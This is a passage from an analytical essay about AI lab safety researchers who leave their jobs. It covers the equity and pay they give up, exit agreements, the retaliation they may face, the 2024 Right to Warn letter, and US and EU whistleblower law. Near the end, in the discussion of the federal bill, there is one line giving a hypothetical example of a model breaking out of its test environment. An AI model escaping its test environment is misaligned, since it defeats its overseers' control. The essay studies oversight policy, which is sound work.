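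Lab employees also help decide who gets money. Nanda was a regranter on Manifund, with a budget of other people's donations to distribute, while he worked for Google DeepMind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also support a fund of more than $10 million for independent research, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million alignment research programme.

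Some nonprofits need the labs' cooperation more than their money. AVERI wants auditors to have secure access to companies' private information, and it plans pilot projects with the companies. No law requires a lab to cooperate with a particular institute, so Brundage has good reason to stay on good terms with the people he would like to audit. A former employee who called those people reckless on television would probably find this kind of work harder to get.

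Employees' donations may soon matter more than any existing fund. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity. Parikh reports that funders are very interested in how to spend "billions of dollars" from AI company employees. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. The lower figure is about a thousand times Tallinn's whole 2025 round. But these sums are pledges and forecasts, and much of the money will go to causes other than AI.

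If even a small part of this money arrives, a researcher who resigns in 2027 can expect to raise funds much more easily than Kokotajlo could in 2024. EA Funds believes that the field will run short of organisations before it runs short of money, which would help anyone with the experience to found one. The expected reward for leaving a lab would rise, but the extra reward for criticising it might not, because quiet leavers can found organisations too and many of the new donors will owe their fortunes to the labs.

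It is hard to say how those donors will treat critics. A person whose wealth is in Anthropic shares might be more willing to fund a critic of OpenAI than a critic of Anthropic, so a researcher's welcome could depend on which lab he had left. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, yet the round he funded in 2025 recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, whose proposals would stop Anthropic's main work. The employees who gave to AVERI want more scrutiny of their own industry, if Brundage describes them correctly.

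### The leavers nobody counts

Among researchers who leave publicly, those with successful later careers are the easiest to find. Kokotajlo, Brundage and Adler are easy to trace because they run organisations with websites, and journalists call them whenever somebody else resigns. A researcher who criticised her lab, spent a year looking for work and then took a job at a bank would leave almost no trace. AIWI has compiled the cases of named AI whistleblowers as guidance for others, but it can't include people whose names never became public.

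Even the seven exits at the centre of this debate are less encouraging than the famous careers suggest. Leike, Kokotajlo and Adler found prominent work connected with AI safety. Mrinank Sharma said he meant to study poetry and disappear from view. Zoë Hitzig already held a fellowship at Harvard, so her academic position can't have been a reward for resigning. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson left only in the autumn of 2026, and it may be too early to judge how they have fared, since AVERI's history suggests that a leaver's next project can take more than a year to appear.

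People who left quietly and then failed are just as hard to find. Comparing Kokotajlo with Sutskever and Murati covers only visible successes and leaves out former lab employees who tried to start a company and found no investors. The difference in outcomes between criticising a lab and keeping silent could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears from these careers.

A fair sample would start with everyone who worked on safety at a lab on a particular date, listed before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. Researchers would sort the departures into public exits, quiet exits and dismissals, using what each person said at the time. They would then compare people with similar seniority, skills and earlier ties to the safety community, because a well-connected scientist is likely to find a good job however they leave. They would record each person's pay, months without work and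 kind of work found, ideally for several years. They would also follow the people who stayed, whose shares may have multiplied in value.

One lab would provide too few cases to compare people who leave publicly with those who leave quietly. Kokotajlo's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 imply a net loss of only about fourteen people working on AGI safety. Suppose seven left publicly and seven quietly, and that six of the public group but only three of the quiet group found work in AI safety within a year. If leaving publicly made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

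Later careers also show only what people received, but people decided whether to leave based on what they expected. An anonymous survey of current lab staff could measure those expectations by asking what they think they would earn three years after a public exit, after a quiet one, and if they stayed. It would include people too worried about money to leave, and the answers would not depend on who later became famous.

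## Pay and shares given up by leaving

A researcher considering resigning can only guess at future grants and job offers, but she can calculate most of what she would lose. Her salary and vesting dates are in her contract, and if her employer is publicly traded, the share price is public. Outsiders seldom see the contract, so they often argue about what an exit cost without knowing the main figures.

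### How the labs pay

Many lab researchers expect to earn more from shares than from salary. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month (about $1.28 million a year), according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Such figures normally include share awards at their value on the day of the grant, so the cash salary is smaller, and any later rise in the shares' value is not counted.

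Part of the award may be options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which made the average option worth about $80.

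Vested options belong to the employee, but American companies often give leavers only about 90 days to exercise them. Someone with 100,000 options at the average exercise price would need $291,000 to buy shares worth $8.3 million, and might owe tax as well. If the company isn't yet public, she might not be able to sell shares to cover those bills, so without enough savings she could lose options she had already earned.

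The labs have shortened the time before the first shares vest. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, told Mills that new employees there wait six months. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had ended its own six-month wait and that xAI had made a similar change. If a researcher with a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years resigns after four months, she keeps about $333,000 with no waiting period and nothing with a six-month wait.

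How much people receive from a large pay package also depends on how long they stay. Kabir reports that in September 2026 a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year. If that package vested evenly over four years, three-quarters of it had not vested when the researcher left.

Some Anthropic employees sold shares privately to investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion the following March, but its staff still depend on private sales because the company is not expected to list until 2027, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter on Anthropic's filing (2026).

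### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic set its IPO price at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, its 5,300 employees held shares and options worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*).

The average is misleading because a few hundred early employees own so much. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the median employee held about $10 million. These estimates come from a model of share ownership and may include shares that employees have yet to earn.

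An employee who leaves before her company goes public gives up unvested shares that might turn out to be worthless. After the listing, the shares have a public price and she could soon sell them, so giving them up is closer to giving up cash.

Companies usually bar insiders from selling shares for 180 days after a listing, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic, however, let employees other than its founders sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day, with another 35 percent to follow after its 2026 results, Fore reports. Up to 315 million shares were eligible for sale that day, including some owned by former employees, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). People who had resigned could therefore sell some of the shares they had earned as soon as their former colleagues could.

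Anthropic's employees also receive Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few matters. It carries no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it doesn't add to a leaver's financial loss.

In the first two days, the share price fell from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the first day's close and $88.30 at the second's. Unvested shares worth $2.5 million at the opening price were worth $1.98 million by the end of the second day. Anyone judging how much a researcher was willing to give up should use the price at the time she decided to leave.

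### One researcher's losses

Suppose a researcher has a share grant worth $5 million at today's price that vests evenly over four years, and she resigns halfway through. She keeps the $2.5 million that has vested and forfeits the rest. Her salary also falls from $400,000 a year at the lab to $150,000 at a nonprofit, so she earns $500,000 less in salary over the next two years.

Leaving therefore costs her $3 million before tax, the same as in the earlier model of a researcher's decision. Her lab pay comes to $1.65 million a year, which seems reasonable for a researcher because it is somewhat above Anthropic's average for all staff.

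Her loss depends heavily on the share price. It would be $5.5 million if the price doubled over the two years and $1.75 million if it halved. The calculation also leaves out any new shares the lab would have granted her for staying, so $3 million is probably too low for someone the lab was keen to keep.

The value of forfeited shares overstates the cost of leaving for someone who moves to another lab. Companies often compensate new recruits for shares they forfeit elsewhere. If the new lab did so and matched her salary, a researcher would lose almost nothing. Jan Leike received a new grant of shares when he moved to Anthropic, so leaving OpenAI cost him less than the value of the shares he forfeited there.

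### Researchers who are already rich

If how much a loss hurts depends on what fraction it is of the money a person would otherwise have had, losing $3 million hurts a researcher less if she has already sold shares for $20 million. The researcher in the example would have had $5.8 million if she had stayed for two years, so the $3 million she gives up is 52 percent of the total. With another $20 million from selling shares, it would be only 11.6 percent.

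On this assumption, the richer researcher's loss of $3 million is as informative as a loss of about $670,000 by the first researcher (11.6 percent of her $5.8 million). With that smaller sum in the earlier model, the richer researcher's public exit raises the estimated chance of a serious problem at the lab from 20 percent to 48 percent, compared with 97 percent for the first researcher's exit.

| Researcher | Keeps or earns over two years | Gives up | Share given up | Chance of a problem after a public exit |
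|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through a $5 million grant, no other savings | $2.8 million | $3 million | 52% | 97% |
| The same, with $20 million from earlier share sales | $22.8 million | $3 million | 12% | 48% |
| Hired in July 2023 with a grant now worth $100 million | $83.6 million | $17.2 million | 17% | 57% |

The researcher in the last row resigns in November 2026, after 40 of her 48 months. Real employees are in a similar position. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*, people whom Anthropic hired in 2023 held stock worth nine figures and could sell up to $25 million of it on the first day. The researcher in the last row forfeits nearly six times as much money as the one in the first row, but her exit is weaker evidence, and a newspaper that reported only the sums would make it look much stronger.

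The assumption will be wrong for some people. A wealthy researcher may still care a lot about becoming wealthier. Or she may have promised most of her shares to charity, so forfeiting them would mean giving less to causes she supports. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and many employees have made pledges too. Someone who believes her donations would save lives might find it very hard to give up $17 million, even if she never meant to spend it on herself.

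Wealth also affects how many people leave. As Anthropic's employees gain the right to sell more of their stock during 2027, hundreds of them will be able to retire whenever they like. More of them will probably leave with public warnings because more can afford to. Anyone who sees public exits rise that year should check whether quiet exits have risen too before concluding that conditions at the company have worsened.

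### The cost of criticism itself

Every loss in the examples so far comes from leaving, so someone who left quietly would lose the same money. The researcher with the $5 million grant gave up a fortune to stop working at the lab, and then warned the public. People often describe cases like hers less accurately, as giving up a fortune to warn the public.

Her departure is still informative, since few people take a large pay cut without a strong reason. But the reason could be exhaustion, a quarrel with a manager or a sick parent. If she has already decided to leave for a reason like that, she loses no further pay by criticizing the lab. In the model, a warning that leaves her no worse off on balance raises an observer's estimate of the chance of a serious problem only from 20 to 33 percent. To count the whole $3 million as evidence, the observer has to believe that her fears about the lab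 made her leave.

A former employee who keeps her shares can lose money by criticizing the lab. If she owns $80 million of stock and her warning lowers the price by 1 percent, she loses $800,000. One resignation is unlikely to move the price of a company worth more than $1 trillion by that much. A law that stopped the training of more powerful models could lower it by far more, so a former employee who campaigns for such a law while holding shares in a lab could lose much more if she succeeds. Someone who has sold all her stock no longer takes that risk.

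A contract can make criticism much more expensive by letting the lab cancel vested shares. Suppose the researcher has $2.5 million of vested shares and would lose them if she criticised the lab. Even if she has already decided to leave, speaking costs her $2.5 million more than staying silent. If she speaks anyway, her warning raises the estimated chance of a serious problem to 93 percent instead of 33 percent.

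Among researchers at a lab with a serious problem, the contract also reduces the share who speak out, from 98 percent to 31 percent in the model. The public hears far fewer warnings, although it has better reason to believe each one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars" (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024).

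Employees had generally assumed that their vested shares belonged to them, just like salary they had already been paid. Piper later reported that in two cases she had reviewed, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign long and complicated documents. The company could also bar former employees from its share sales. Since OpenAI was private, someone who was barred might hold her shares for years without being able to sell them.

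Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. He told the *New York Times* that he risked losing vested shares worth about $1.7 million, and he wrote on the forum LessWrong that they made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The sum is smaller than the $3 million in the worked example, but it was a much larger share of his wealth.

He also forfeited his unvested shares, but anyone who left at that point would have done so, so that loss shows only that he wanted to leave. He could have secured the $1.7 million by signing, but he risked it to remain free to criticise OpenAI.

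OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first report. In a post on X, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so from people who refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said he was embarrassed by it.

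Altman also said that he had not known about the provision, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Piper then reported that company documents from 2023 with his signature gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without knowing what they contained, since chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely. The documents show that the powers were in the founding papers for the company's equity scheme as well as in a form for leavers.

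On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing most past employees from their promises not to criticise it. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so some people may have remained bound.

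Kokotajlo kept his vested shares. Investors valued OpenAI at roughly $80 billion when he left and at $852 billion less than two years later. His shares will have risen less than the company's valuation because OpenAI has issued many new ones, but if he still holds his, they are probably worth several times $1.7 million.

Kokotajlo refused before the story broke, when OpenAI's paperwork still put everything that had vested at risk, so he was taking a gamble even if refusing turned out to cost him nothing. The size of that gamble depends on how likely he thought the company was to carry out its threat. If he put the chance at one in two, he was accepting an expected loss of $850,000 and a serious risk of losing most of his family's savings. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision, but only after Kokotajlo had refused.

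People who signed the non-disparagement agreement could not even mention it, so an observer can learn little from their silence. Cullen O'Keefe also left quietly, but he stated that he was under no non-disparagement obligation to the company, so his lack of criticism is more informative.

### Exit terms since 2024

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also promised not to cancel vested units, even for people who never signed a release. A departing employee can still negotiate a private settlement that pays extra for silence, and outsiders might never learn of it. But an ordinary employee who resigns from OpenAI today has good reason to expect that she can criticise it and keep her vested units.

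Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. This protects warnings about dangerous models but may not protect complaints about how managers treat their staff, and many resignation letters contain both.

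Less is public about Google DeepMind. Its employees receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is publicly traded, so they can sell vested shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had agreed not to join a competitor for up to a year after leaving, while Google continued to pay them. Such a clause can make leaving less attractive to researchers who want to work for a competitor. But it applies whether or not they criticize the company, so it gives them no extra reason to stay silent unless the agreement also restricts what they may say.

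xAI's terms are the hardest to establish, because xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that SpaceX could exclude former employees from its share sales if it judged that they had acted dishonestly towards the company. It could also take back the shares of people whom it dismissed for cause and pay them nothing. A company with that much discretion can discourage criticism without mentioning it in a contract, since a former employee can't be sure what her employer will call dishonest. It is unclear whether xAI's staff ever accepted the same terms.

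SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, which weakens one of those powers. Once former employees can sell their shares on an exchange, they no longer need the company to invite them to a sale. The same will be true at OpenAI if it lists in 2027. Until then, a former OpenAI researcher who has criticised the company relies on its promise to treat her fairly when it arranges the next sale.

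## What speaking out costs beyond leaving

If a researcher resigns with her vested shares and then criticises the lab, her old manager may stop recommending her, a rival lab may hesitate to hire her, and she may need a lawyer. A colleague who leaves quietly on the same day gives up the same pay but avoids these risks.

Such losses are hard to express in money, but even modest ones make a warning stronger evidence of a problem. In the earlier model, if she expects her warning to cost her the equivalent of $500,000 on balance, it raises the estimated chance of a serious problem at the lab to 43 percent, compared with 33 percent if she expects it to cost her nothing.

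A researcher's warning signals her sincerity through what she expects to lose by speaking out, so an exaggerated fear of retaliation makes the signal as strong as a well-founded fear would. But her fear doesn't prove how labs actually treat their critics. The best evidence of that is legal documents, followed by named accounts, anonymous accounts, and finally fears that nobody has tested.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

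The most detailed accusations of retaliation come from people who were dismissed rather than people who resigned. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

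According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody put it in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she still had access from earlier recruiting work because the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it.

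OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader also told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

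These accounts come from named people, but OpenAI disputes them and has not published the details that might settle the matter. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee may break a rule about information and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against people it already distrusts. To check whether that happened, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing.

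The dismissal of the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI says it had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody can prove whether such a firing is retaliation, and that this uncertainty discourages the people who remain.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". If so, employees will expect to lose more by speaking out, even if OpenAI's version of events is correct. But the three can only report what they have heard from colleagues, and they are not neutral about the mood at the company because they have just lost their jobs there in a dispute.

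OpenAI's staff express strong fears in public. Leo Gao, a researcher there, signed the July 2026 letter from lab employees and added that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The dispute over the three dismissals is about what the researchers read and what they told outsiders. Judging from these cases, employees risk more by sharing internal details than by predicting catastrophe.

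If the same is true of people who leave, the safest resignation letter is a vague one. Someone who describes a failed test or quotes an internal message in her letter gives outsiders something to check, but also gives the company more grounds to accuse her of breaking a promise. So a letter may be vague because its writer is careful, even if she has something specific to report.

### Jobs, references and research access

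A researcher whom every frontier lab refused to hire would have to change careers, but Anthropic's quick hiring of Jan Leike shows that not all labs refuse researchers who speak out. Neel Nanda signed an open letter criticising AI companies' confidentiality agreements in June 2024 while working at Google DeepMind, where he still leads a research team.

A researcher less eminent than Leike who says that every lab is reckless gives all of them a reason to be wary of hiring her. But she may not want to work for any of them, so their refusal would matter little to her. Jacob Coxon, for example, planned to leave the industry anyway.

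Most of the other well-known researchers who left founded nonprofits or went into other work, so they haven't really tested whether labs blacklist critics. The fear is plausible, but no case has been documented so far. Evidence would be hard to find because an effective blacklist would leave little in writing and labs seldom tell applicants why they were rejected.

Speaking out can also hurt a researcher's references. Large employers often confirm only a former employee's dates and job title, so the private opinion of someone who worked with her matters more. A manager who feels that she betrayed the team can do damage by sounding lukewarm, and she will probably never find out. The best evidence for this kind of harm is anonymous. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a lab insider who expected "subtle, indirect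 consequences" from using the company's official reporting channels. A public accusation would presumably cause more resentment than an internal report.

Anyone who leaves a lab loses access to its unreleased models and internal data, whether or not they criticise it. A critic can also lose the access that labs give to outsiders they trust. Miles Brundage's auditing institute kept its free use of OpenAI's models despite his mild criticism. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end METR's work or limit what auditors could see. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

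In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch and two co-authors complain more broadly that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is hardly neutral. But the argument points to a real weakness, since a company that chooses its own auditors can also stop inviting them.

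### Lawyers and subpoenas

The clearest written evidence of legal pressure on departing employees is OpenAI's old exit agreements, which the company abandoned in 2024. A lawsuit over a resignation letter would leave court records, and none appears in coverage of the seven best-known exits. A threat might leave no public trace, because someone who receives a letter warning them about confidentiality may delete a paragraph.

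OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas are firmer evidence, though they went to campaigners and not to former employees. In early August, OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode, a nonprofit campaigning for a California law on AI safety, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025), *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill.

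On 19 August, a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI demanded all his communications with journalists, lawmakers, other advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

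Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding in the company's legal battle with Elon Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. Kwon said that it was normal for a sheriff to serve the papers, and that the company had only commented on the bill, not opposed it. Johnston replied that he would gladly have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

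Nobody disputes that OpenAI sent the subpoenas, but its purpose is in doubt. Because OpenAI is fighting Musk in court, it has a legitimate reason to ask whether he pays its critics. Messages between campaigners and former employees might also reveal some coordination, but demanding all of them goes far beyond asking about funding.

A former employee's private conversations with campaigners may not stay private, a risk she avoids if she leaves quietly and doesn't talk to them. If she explains OpenAI's safety tests to a small nonprofit over email, OpenAI's lawyers could later obtain those emails, even if she never published anything. If she described anything confidential, she could then need her own lawyer.

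### Visas, insults and friendships

A foreign researcher who resigns from an American lab may also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change status or leave. The same limit applies to people who leave quietly, so speaking out adds to the risk only if it slows the search for a new employer. For example, if a researcher would need 45 days to find one after leaving quietly but 75 after criticizing the lab publicly, speaking out would make her miss the deadline.

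That fear is based on reasoning rather than a documented case. Some foreign employees do speak publicly while still employed. Christian Ryan, who works at Anthropic, began his comment on the July 2026 letter with "As a foreign national" and called an American-backed effort to pace AI "existential". But he was supporting a letter that his chief executive had signed, so he had little reason to worry about his job.

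Public insults are easier to prove because anyone can read them, and Mrinank Sharma, David Robinson and Coxon all received some. The labs' official replies to departing employees have been more courteous, but Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were spreading "vague rumors" to discredit her and the other two. She made this claim under her own name, but it relies on what others told her.

Harm to friendships is the hardest consequence to judge. A researcher who says that nobody should work at the lab is telling her friends there that they are doing something wrong. If she also campaigns for strict limits on training, she is asking for a law that could sharply reduce the value of their shares. Some of her friends will resent this, though they are unlikely to tell a reporter.

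The public evidence suggests that a break with former colleagues is avoidable. Several of Coxon's colleagues supported him by name, and Robinson spoke warmly of the people he had worked with. But friends who drift away from a leaver have no reason to announce it, so such examples make the cost look smaller than it is.

### The *Right to Warn* letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reports that the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

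The signatories argued that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models but have only weak duties to share it. Confidentiality agreements prevented employees from telling the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

They asked each company for four commitments. The company would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with a former employee's vested shares. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It would also let employees raise these concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

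Under the fourth commitment, which went furthest, the companies would promise not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use the anonymous process once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to be free to go straight to the public until then. A company could object that an employee might honestly misjudge what needs to be public and reveal information that helps a competitor or a hacker.

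Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only signatory then employed at a lab who gave his name. The signatories wrote, "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," and the anonymity of those who still depended on OpenAI for their pay supports this.

Two of the seven who had already left OpenAI also withheld their names. They no longer had OpenAI jobs to lose, and the company had told former employees twelve days earlier that it would not cancel their vested shares. Perhaps they did not trust that promise, or had signed one of the mutual agreements that OpenAI had not released people from. They may also have wanted to keep future employers from seeing their names on the letter, or may just have disliked publicity.

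Thirteen signatures can't show how common such fears were, because the letter omits people who were too frightened to sign even anonymously, as well as people who disagreed with it. Anonymity also reduces a signatory's credibility, because readers cannot judge what an unnamed person was in a position to know.

In July 2026, by contrast, many lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) covered it on the day it appeared.

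The 2024 and 2026 letters tested different things, so the second doesn't show that the fear of 2024 had gone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Their employees needed no courage to agree with their employer, and the letter accused no company of misconduct.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post the same day arguing that predictions of AI doom and centralised control were themselves more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, had both signed. They may have done so before they knew what Zuckerberg would write, and senior people can disagree with their boss more safely than junior ones. Still, both publicly took a position that their chief executive opposed.

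### What lab employees say about reporting problems

Employees who trust their company's internal channels have less need to resign publicly to raise a concern. Campaigners who interviewed current and former lab insiders found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. The accounts are anonymous, and the campaigners chose which to quote while urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so the accounts show that such distrust exists but not how widespread it is.

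AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has designed a survey that could give a better idea. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Answers are anonymous, and AIWI controls how it recruits respondents to make sure they work at a lab. It plans to publish a report but will not rank the companies, which removes one reason for employees to make their employer look better or worse.

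The sample may still be skewed, because worried people are more likely to answer a whistleblower group's questions. Suppose that employees who distrust their company's channels are three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If 60 percent of respondents reported distrust, the true share among all employees would be a third. AIWI could partly correct for this by comparing early respondents with those who needed several reminders, since reluctant respondents probably resemble people who never answer.

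The companies describe very different channels for staff to report concerns. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company listed only its human resources department and direct disclosure to an authority, while another listed six channels, including its board and an independent third party. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares the published policies of seven labs and finds that they vary widely in how well they protect people from retaliation and how independent the reviewers are.

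According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a weakness of OpenAI's policy is that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. An employee might reasonably wonder whether those lawyers would put the company's interests ahead of hers. If she resigns publicly instead of using the channel, the company may say, correctly, that she never raised the matter internally.

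### Which warnings the law protects

Researchers can publish opinions about a former employer without a whistleblower law, but they need one if the company punishes them for speaking or sues them for revealing something. Existing laws don't suit most public exits because they protect reports to particular people about particular kinds of wrongdoing, while a resignation letter is usually public and describes legal conduct.

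California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has long protected employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or within the company, according to the Institute for Law & AI. SB 53, a frontier AI law the state passed in 2025, protects all employees of the companies it covers when they report violations of SB 53 itself. It goes further for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, protecting them when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, according to the institute's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

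It is unclear exactly who belongs to that smaller group. A safety lead such as Steven Adler probably would have qualified if the law had existed when he worked at OpenAI. Coxon trained models and Zoë Hitzig objected to advertising, so neither seems to qualify. Contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

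The danger also has to be very large. The California Legislature's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher's concern that a model would help someone poison thirty people would not meet the first threshold.

SB 53 protects safety researchers who meet all these conditions only if they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and authorised investigators inside the company, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The list does not include newspapers or X. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, which partly grants the second request in the *Right to Warn* letter.

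In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch consider the law's whistleblower protections inadequate as written but think the state could make up for much of this by interpreting them generously. In November 2026, California was still making important choices about how to apply the law, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would cover more kinds of danger than SB 53. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is legal and far smaller than SB 53 requires. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresees that a model will break out of its test environment and tells the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect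 that employee.

The bill summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 1792* would protect warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, but not to the public. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. Those remedies are of little use to a researcher who resigned by choice.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when two of its sponsors proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. Congress had adopted neither measure by late August. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the original bill could leave out evaluators whom a lab hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

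European law is more favourable to people who go public. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers former employees and protects some public disclosures, such as those made when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report or when the public is in imminent danger. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to violations of the act, from August 2026 according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

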